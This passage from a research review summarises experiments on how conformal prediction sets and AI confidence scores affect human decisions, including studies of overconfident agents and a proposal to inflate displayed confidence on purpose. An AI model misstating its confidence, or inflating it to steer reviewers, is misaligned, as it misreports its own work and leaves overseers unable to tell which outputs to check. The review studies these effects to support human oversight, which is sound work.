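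In one task, participants guessed the occupation of a person in a photograph. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of young people, but by only 8% for older people. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for young people and fell by 9% for older people. Neither result for older people differed significantly from no effect, but with equal coverage the gap between the most and least helped groups widened in all three tasks. When participants identified emotions in recorded speech, ordinary sets helped about equally with male and female voices, but equal coverage removed most of the benefit for male voices.

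The cause seems to be the length of the sets. Some groups were harder for the model, so their sets had to list more answers to include the right one more often. In the photograph task, equalizing coverage cut the largest gap in coverage between groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but increased the largest gap in average set length from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. People did worse with the longer sets.

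Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set lengths equal instead. That would probably narrow the gap in people's accuracy, but sets would then omit the right answer more often for the groups the model handles badly. Reviewers would need to know this, and a single coverage figure for the whole system would hide it.

### Does coverage match what a decision-maker needs?

Experiments can show whether a particular set helped with a particular task. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) raises a more general objection, that a coverage guarantee has no clear connection to a good decision. Someone with calibrated probabilities can work out the expected loss of each option and choose the option with the smallest. A conformal set doesn't allow this because it doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so two people with the same set and the same goals could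 reasonably act differently. Calibrated probabilities have problems too, for example when the person has private information to combine with them, but it is clear how an ideal decision-maker would use them.

A set can also leave out the answer that matters most, because conformal prediction treats every omission as equally bad, whatever its consequences. In the earlier example, four answers had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. Suppose the answers are possible illnesses, and the third is a dangerous infection. Treating it does 1 unit of harm and failing to treat it does 20, so treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of infection exceeds 5%. If the probabilities are calibrated, the doctor should treat a 12% chance of infection. But the 90% set lists only the first two illnesses, and a doctor who relied on it would send the patient home without that treatment.

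Answer sets can also include too many answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who took every listed class seriously could order needless tests.

A month before the objection appeared, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani et al., 2025) proved that sets are the right form of information for a certain kind of cautious person. This person wants the best result they can count on in, say, 90% of cases, rather than the best result on average. Given a set with 90% coverage, they look at the worst outcome each action could have if the truth is in the set, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the set contains two illnesses.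 One drug cures the first and does nothing for the second, while another helps moderately with both. The cautious person prescribes the drug that helps with both, however likely each illness is. They lose nothing by not knowing the probabilities, provided that the set is the best possible one for their decision.

Later work has extended this defence. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses how to minimise expected loss when only the coverage guarantee is known, assuming the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers decisions that change the outcome, such as treatments, and builds a separate set for each possible action.

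These results partly answer the objection by showing that coverage can be exactly what a decision-maker needs. However, they apply to someone who cares about the worst case within the set and accepts whatever happens outside it. For the patient with a possible infection, the main concern is what happens outside the set. An operator approving an agent's commands is in the same position if the rare bad outcome is a deleted database. Higher coverage would reduce the problem but make the sets longer.

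The proofs also require more of the set than a standard system provides. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), any set with the required coverage gives the cautious person some guarantee, but only a set designed around the payoffs of their decision gives the best one. A developer who doesn't know the overseer's payoffs cannot build that set. The basic version of the result also requires 90% coverage for each case as it comes up. Ordinary conformal prediction provides that coverage only on average, so the guarantee for the decision also holds only on average.

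A display could restore much of the information that a set discards by listing each candidate with a calibrated probability and adding any dangerous possibility that fell below the cut-off. Neither of the two main trials tested such a display. The conformal sets in both came without probabilities, and the scores that Zhang and colleagues showed beside the top answers were unreliable on the corrupted images.

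## Does seeing a model's confidence make people more accurate?

The simplest way to show an AI system's uncertainty is to put a confidence score next to its answer. Reviewers can then follow the AI when the score is high and use their own judgment when it is low. In experiments, people often do this, but their final answers don't reliably become more accurate.

### The first experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and made a prediction. They then saw information from an AI model and chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half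 the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores switched more often when confidence was above 80%, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

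The researchers attribute this result to people and the model finding the same cases hard. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every confidence level, although its lead was smaller at the low levels. Low confidence scores therefore discouraged people from relying on predictions that were still at least as good as their own. When the score was high, people had usually made the same prediction already.

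Suppose, for example, that half the cases are easy and half are hard, and that the AI gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that a person does worse than the AI on the easy cases. If they get 55% of the hard cases right, they will be most accurate by following the AI every time, which gives an accuracy of 77.5%, and a confidence score won't help them however well calibrated it is. If they get 70% of the hard cases right, they will be most accurate by following the AI only on the easy ones, which gives 82.5%, and they need the score to know which cases those are.

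Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by removing marital status from its data and telling them so. However, the model was almost as accurate without it (83% on test data, compared with 84%), so the extra fact was of little use. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, and could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument.

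On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People working with the AI also beat both the AI alone and people alone on the other two tasks. The gain over people alone was small for book reviews, where the AI was rarely right about the reviews that people found difficult.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person wrote them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answers tended to make people accept more of them, which made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Giving arguments for two different answers whenever the AI's confidence was low made people agree with its doubtful answers less often, but did not make them better at finding the right one.

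This experiment compared explanations with confidence scores, and no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence. The answer alone may therefore have produced the whole gain, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence for confidence scores.

### Scores, track records and reasons

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to tell people how far to trust an AI system. In the study, 272 people predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's predictions. A third group also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw how often it had been right about similar people.

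The researchers produced that last figure by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first model's errors. The tree sorted people into groups by their attributes, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group. Most confidence scores lack such a reference class.

Behzad and colleagues report that participants were more accurate with any information about the AI's performance than with none. Both the confidence scores and the figures for similar people helped participants judge when to follow the AI, though the figures seemed to help slightly more. The researchers gave half of the AI's errors a low score and half a misleadingly high one, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have missed some errors.

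People may not make full use of an AI even when they have been told how accurate it is overall. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8%. If the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as they had been told, they could have reached about 76% by copying it.

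For each extra point of confidence participants had in their first answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by 42%. When they then saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they became more confident but no more accurate (48.8% correct).

In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues tested whether adding probabilities to the AI's answer helped. They selected questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them. On the visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for every option were right 60.5% of the time. This was the highest accuracy of any group, but it was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the answer alone. The other experiment used LSAT questions, with 20 people in each group.

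| Shown on the LSAT questions | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing probabilities seems to have made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, so their accuracy stayed about the same. The AI's own explanations worked much better, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues had found. This may be because readers can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the text in front of them, and because the 2026 experiment used ChatGPT-5, which produces far better arguments than its predecessors. The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment and were at most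 two sentences long. The groups were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

An explanation can also describe what makes the model uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents a way to generate such explanations for automated fact-checking. But Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. It may then give people unjustified confidence in the output.

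### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

A trial found that professionals did better when they saw less of an AI's uncertainty. For *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each reviewed simplified versions of 50 real loan applications and decided which to approve, earning 10 cents for every correct decision. An AI model had estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. The specialists saw no estimate for ten applications and the exact estimate for another ten. For the other thirty, they learned only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

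The researchers had worked out in advance that 50% should be the best of these, by the same kind of reasoning as the cost-loss threshold. Let *p* be the probability of repayment, *G* the gain from a loan that the applicant repays and *B* the loss from one that they don't. Approval is the better choice when *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *G*).

In the trial, wrong approvals and wrong denials counted equally, so the threshold for approving a loan was 50%. If a bad loan lost four times as much as a good one earned, the threshold would be 80%.

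This calculation leaves out anything the specialist learns from reading the application. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the threshold is still close to the best one if a small change in it has little effect on how often people follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it are fairly typical of all cases.

| Signal from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Probability of repayment | 70% |
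| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Specialists made significantly more correct decisions with the 50% signal than with any other display, and they decided about three seconds faster with it than with the probability. Seeing the probability was not significantly better than having no AI help.

Hiding information can help because people gave their own impressions too much weight. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment, but something in the application bothers the specialist, who denies the loan. If the specialist sees only "above 50%", which also covers applicants with an 80% or 90% chance, they take it as stronger evidence and approve the loan. The specialists' impressions added nothing to the AI's estimate, so they would have done best by always following the AI, which would have made them right 82% of the time.

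The 50% signal is effectively the AI's recommendation without its confidence. The trial therefore makes the comparison that Bansal and colleagues left out, and the recommendation alone did better. In LeClerc's road-salting game, however, advice made little difference, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the probability. The salting players had no evidence besides the forecast, whereas the loan specialists also had the application, which they trusted too much.

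A display that makes people defer to the AI will improve accuracy wherever the AI's judgments are better than theirs. But it could do harm where reviewers can spot errors that the AI misses, because they would lose the clue about where to look. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention another team's fact-checking experiment, in which grouping the AI's scores into categories brought no benefit. When the 149 specialists were offered a choice at the end, 69 wanted the probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI.

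### Rejecting confident accusations

People may also resist a confident AI because of what it claims. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 373 people who judged whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Half the accounts were truthful and half contained lies. Participants saw an AI lie detector's verdict on each account, shown as a point on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and gave their own verdict on the same scale.

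The researchers used a fictitious lie detector that was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. They told each group its detector's accuracy and assigned the confidence of each verdict at random. When the more accurate detector called an account a lie, people rated the account an average of 17 points closer to the truthful end of a 100-point scale than the detector did. When it called an account truthful, they rated the account only 3 points closer to the lie end. People tended to depart further from lie verdicts that were shown with higher confidence. Their judgments separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone.

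Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because someone who always answered 50 would be 45 points from a verdict of 5 but only 5 points from a verdict of 45. However, people departed further from more confident verdicts only when those verdicts were accusations. For verdicts of truthfulness, the distance stayed about the same. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty, dislike accusing others and overrate their ability to detect lies.

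People should have followed the detector more closely, since it was right 89% of the time. But they lost no accuracy by ignoring its displayed confidence, which was random and so unrelated to whether an accusation was correct. The single scale also cannot distinguish doubt about an accusation from reluctance to act on it.

### Knowing one's own ability

To use a confidence score well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they often misjudge. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Some participants saw an AI model's calibrated probability for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and it outperformed about 94% of people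 working alone.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the stated probability was on the right side of 50%. The AI's help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of people with this help would have done better by copying the AI. The baseline was people working without AI, so the gain reflects the AI's accuracy in judging faces as well as its calibration.

Caplin and colleagues measured how well people knew their own ability, using the photographs people judged without AI help. They subtracted each person's accuracy from their average confidence, so someone who was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time was overconfident by 15 points. About four-fifths of people were overconfident, and the average gap was 10.6 points.

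Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI. Being one standard deviation better at this was associated with an extra gain of 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average benefit. The largest estimated gain, nearly 10 points, was for people who were poor at the task and knew it. Overconfident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while underconfident people did relatively badly when it was wrong.

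These are differences between people, not effects of training, so improving someone's self-knowledge might not produce the same gain. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that even training sessions of under an hour can improve calibration, but they did not test one. Their participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to find out how good they were, and the same is true of reviewers who see no outcomes.

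### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designers ask reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They hope reviewers will think for themselves and notice when they disagree with the AI, because disagreement is useful evidence about whether the AI is wrong.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a reviewer on 70%, and that their errors are independent. They agree 66% of the time, and the AI is then right in 0.63/0.66 of cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, it is right in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. The reviewer from earlier, who should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 8.3%, would have to check every answer if they knew only that the AI is right 90% of the time. If they formed their own opinion first, they could accept the answers they agree with and check only the other 34%. This saves no time if forming an opinion takes as long as a check,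 and it saves less if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

The loan trial is one of the few experiments to vary this step. For most applications, the specialists estimated the chance of repayment before they saw the AI's signal. For a random tenth, they gave an estimate only after seeing everything. The timing had no systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates. Reading the AI's signal before the application, which also happened in a random tenth of cases, made no systematic difference either.

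People can still be misled by an AI when they decide before seeing its answer. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw an AI's classification and then gave a final answer. On articles where the AI's labels were entirely wrong, the share of people's answers that matched the reference labels fell from 26% at first to 18% after they saw the AI's classification. Their confidence rose whether the AI was right or wrong. Nobody in this comparison saw the AI's answer first, so people might have done even worse if they had not answered on their own beforehand.

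Answering first can also make people less willing to change their minds. Participants in the visual puzzle experiment answered before they saw the AI's answer, and the more confident they were, the less the AI's answer influenced them. That is helpful if their confidence is justified, but most participants in the photograph experiment were overconfident.

### Does expertise change the result?

Professional experience did not solve these problems in the loan trial. Without AI help, the specialists were right 68% of the time, compared with the 66% they would have scored by approving everyone. Specialists with fewer years in the industry did worse alone but gained more from the AI, apparently because they were more willing to use it. In an experiment that Caplin and colleagues describe, AI help also failed to improve radiologists' performance, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters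 of them.

Experts can also misread an unfamiliar display. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller et al., 2026) tested forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent on 12 ward managers and deputies and four nurses at a hospital. In some versions, a shaded band marked the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and a button opened a short explanation.

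Participants identified the days that needed a change of staffing almost perfectly, with or without the bands. They were much worse at identifying the day with the least uncertain forecast of care needs, averaging 0.38 out of 1. The bands also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence could be appropriate if the forecasts were uncertain, but people who misread the bands could not tell which days deserved more doubt. Adding a chart of how past forecasts had turned out improved answers to one question about uncertainty but not the other.

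With 16 participants, this study is better evidence about comprehension than about decision quality. Still, it suggests that years of drawing up rotas do not teach people to read prediction intervals. Expertise should matter most when professionals have information that the model lacks. The loan specialists had no such information, because the AI had access to everything on the application. A ward manager who knows that two nurses are about to go on leave, or a doctor who has examined the patient, can add information.

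### When a calibrated score can help

The most direct test of whether seeing confidence scores makes people more accurate used AI models of different quality. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Participants chose a category, saw the AI's advice, chose again and then learned the right answer. Some saw only the AI's top choice highlighted, while others saw all 16 categories shaded, with darker green for higher confidence.

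Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when people used the best of three models, which was more accurate than the average person. It also cut by 30% the odds that people would abandon their first answer, so they seem to have kept more of their own good answers when the AI was unsure. Showing confidence did not significantly change accuracy with a model about as good as people, and it lowered accuracy with the worst model, whose confidence was also the least well calibrated. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so some of the gain with the best model may have come from seeing alternatives.

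People in the puzzle experiments seem to have left some of the useful information in the AI's probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, replacing a person's answer with the AI's only when the AI's top option was well ahead of its second. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiments and tested it on the same answers, so the true gain may be smaller.

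A score can improve a person's unaided judgment only if it is calibrated on cases like the one at hand, and if some scores are given to cases where the person is more likely to be right than the AI. The person also has to recognise those cases, which requires knowing their own ability. Few of the experiments met all these conditions, and the loan trial could not have met them because people had nothing to add.

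Overseers who can check an answer don't have to outperform the AI from memory, so a low score can help them just by showing which answers are worth checking. Most of these experiments did not test this use, because participants could not look beyond the material on the screen. The one medical experiment that allowed web searches, by Villavicencio and colleagues, used overconfident scores, so it does not show whether calibrated scores would prompt people to search.

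## What happens when the model's confidence is wrong?

Many of the experiments with confidence scores used scores that roughly matched how often the AI was right. Overseers at work usually can't tell whether the scores they see are this accurate, because they seldom find out which of the outputs they accepted were wrong.

### Do people notice?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify which of three American cities each photograph showed. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, slightly more often than people working alone (65%). Its confidence averaged 80% in one group, 70% in another and 60% in the third. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more, without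 learning which answers were right.

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was too low. Most thought the scores were about right. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

The scores still changed what people did. The misuse rate, which measures how far people followed wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The disuse rate, which measures how far people rejected right advice, was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one.

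In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new people whether their AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on each practice photograph. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

| AI's average confidence | Did people get the warning and feedback? | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
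| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |

People who were warned that the AI was overconfident followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, so they were no more accurate overall. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as good as before. The warning's wording may have contributed, because it gave the example of an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, and that 20-point gap is twice the real one.

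A developer who knows enough to write such a warning could correct the scores instead. The calibrated groups gained the most in both experiments.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

In that experiment, the researchers set the average confidence and kept each score within 15 points of it, so the scores gave little indication of which answers were right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence is high on the wrong answers and low on the right ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. For each puzzle, a simulated AI offered an answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and ten of its 20 answers were right. In a pilot test, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right.

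On eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five were labeled medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

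Much of the damage came from right answers labelled with low confidence. The researchers calculated an index that is above 1 when people who started out wrong stay wrong more often than they switch to the AI's right answer. The index was 0.54 when the AI's right answers came with high confidence and 6.29 when they came with low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the suitable labels "calibrated", but they are closer to perfect discrimination. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense should be wrong on ten of every 100 outputs it marks 90%, so it would still produce some of the cases that misled people here. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

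### Does correcting the scores change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration alone did not significantly change people's trust or how closely their actions tracked a model's predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers who saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Correcting the model's scores cut the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

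The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of choice from behavioural economics, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

At the researchers' value of γ = 0.71, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The adjusted display offset this by pushing the stated numbers towards 0% and 100%. In both experiments, people's actions then tracked the predictions significantly more closely than with calibrated scores alone, while their trust again stayed the same.

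The researchers measured tracking by correlation, which is a poor test of calibration. If every score is ten points too high and people act on those scores, their decisions get worse but the correlation can stay the same. A higher correlation also doesn't show that people made better decisions.

One group saw probabilities that were unrelated to the outcomes, and they followed them less closely than people whose probabilities were related to the outcomes. Unlike the people judging city photographs, these participants learned the outcome after each decision, which may have helped the first group notice that their probabilities were useless.

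### When a less accurate AI gives better help

An AI that is wrong more often can still be more useful if its confidence scores show where it is wrong. Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of any group of cases right and can choose among three AI systems. AI A gives every answer the same score. The other two give each answer a high or low score, and the person accepts the high-scoring answers and uses their own judgment on the rest.

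| AI | Right answers in 100 cases | Where the high scores fall | Right answers by person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | All scores are the same | 80, by always following the AI |
| B | 70 | On all 70 right answers and no wrong ones | 70 + 60% of 30 = 88 |
| C | 70 | On 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones | 57 + 60% of 40 = 81 |

A person does slightly better with AI C than with AI A, even though C's discrimination is at a realistic level (an AUROC of about 0.86) rather than perfect like AI B's. This advantage depends on how accurate the person is on C's low-scoring cases. If they could get only 30% of those cases right, their best strategy would be to follow C every time, and they would be right 70% of the time, compared with 80% with A.

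In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive the same pattern in a general model. For each level of human ability, there is a confidence score below which people should trust themselves and above which they should follow the AI. The better the scores separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, the more people gain by switching at that point. When people can only guess, they should always follow the AI, and only its accuracy matters.

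In a test of this, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. People were right 55% of the time before they saw the AI's answer.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
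| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time led to significantly better final answers than the three more accurate ones with weaker discrimination. But its AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models on factual questions, and raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points. Participants also saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they had many chances to learn how far to trust the scores.

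### Should designers exaggerate confidence on purpose?

People often give advice too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed compensating for this by showing more confidence than the AI has. They collected several thousand answers from people who could revise their judgments after seeing advice, and found that people kept their original answer about half the time. They then trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, and searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate.

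If *c* is the AI's true confidence in its answer, the display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β)), where *A* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the score unchanged, and a larger β raises every score. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a true 60% becomes 80% and a true 85% becomes 94%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same.

The fitted distortion raised participants' accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks tested, which included naming the period of a painting and spotting sarcasm. The gains were larger where the advice was better. Among British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and by 1.7 points for recognising cities. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the averaged judgment of earlier participants.

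Exaggerated confidence pushes people towards the AI's answer, so it should help most when the AI is much better than they are. Unaided people were correct on 64% of the paintings, 26 points below the advice. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, the AI was only about 5 points better than people, and ten points of overconfidence did harm.

Exaggerating confidence most obviously harms people who use the score correctly. The reviewer from earlier should check anything below about 91.7% confidence. An output with a true confidence of 85% has an expected loss of 9 minutes, so it needs the 5-minute check. If the display shows 94%, the reviewer accepts the output without checking it. The distortion suits the average participant in the original data, but a workplace will include people who differ from that average.

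Exaggerating the AI's confidence may also stop working. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration. Someone who sees outcomes for months could learn that answers marked 94% are right only 85% of the time, and start to discount them. The designer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Once people find out, they may also lose trust in the AI's answers, as they did in the second city experiment.

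Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users, and say the method isn't ready for practical use. An honest display can also get people to rely more on an AI. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's trial, loan specialists made their best decisions when they saw only whether the estimated chance of repayment was above 50%, which withheld information but showed them nothing false.

### How good is current models' confidence?

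On short questions, the best models' stated confidence is fairly close to their accuracy, and some models are underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models in their test, was underconfident on all four types of question. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several more recent models 102 chart-reading tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its average confidence was 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 97.8% but was right 84.3% of the time. A confidence score of 90% can therefore correspond to quite different levels of accuracy, depending on the model.

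Confidence is much less accurate on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one and then attempted them. For the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average probability was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

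The scores were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could reasonably use the scores to decide which conjecture to try first, but not whether the attempt is worth a month's computing budget.

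### Confidence during long tasks

Operators need to know whether an agent is heading for failure early enough to intervene. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer questions that could take dozens of web searches, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The final step's score separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tried exceeded about 0.60. The agents were also overconfident at that stage. Their confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time.

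One likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and they abandoned an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a lead it later drops is weak evidence about its final answer.

Suppose an operator stops every run whose confidence is below 80% at the halfway point. In this study, 68% of those runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the rule is barely better than stopping runs at random. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, although these failures were only 46% of the total. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave more accurate answers than interrupting runs partway through, for a similar number of steps.

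Early scores were more informative when agents worked at a command line, where they changed direction less often. For the three models tested, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Even so, an operator who must approve a command that deletes files cannot wait for the final score.

Results for finished code were worse in an earlier test of models that now have newer versions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a separate copy of each model to review the proposed code and estimate the chance that it worked.

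| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewing copies could read the code but not run tests, whereas the command-line agents had seen the results of their own commands. That may explain part of the difference.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the scores of working and broken code by about the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. A simple statistical correction removed almost all of that model's calibration error. With an AUROC of 0.58, however, most of the corrected scores would have to be near 35%, the overall success rate, so a developer could believe them and still have little idea which code to check.

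### Self-reported and outside measures

Most of these scores are a model's own ratings of its work. Developers can also measure confidence using token probabilities, agreement among repeated runs, or a separate program trained on past successes and failures.

A model's self-reported confidence can be more informative than outside measures. In the web-search experiments, the agent's final self-reported score separated correct from incorrect answers better than every measure based on token probabilities, for all five models. It also generally did better than agreement among eight runs, except on a set of expert exam questions, where agreement did better for both models tested.

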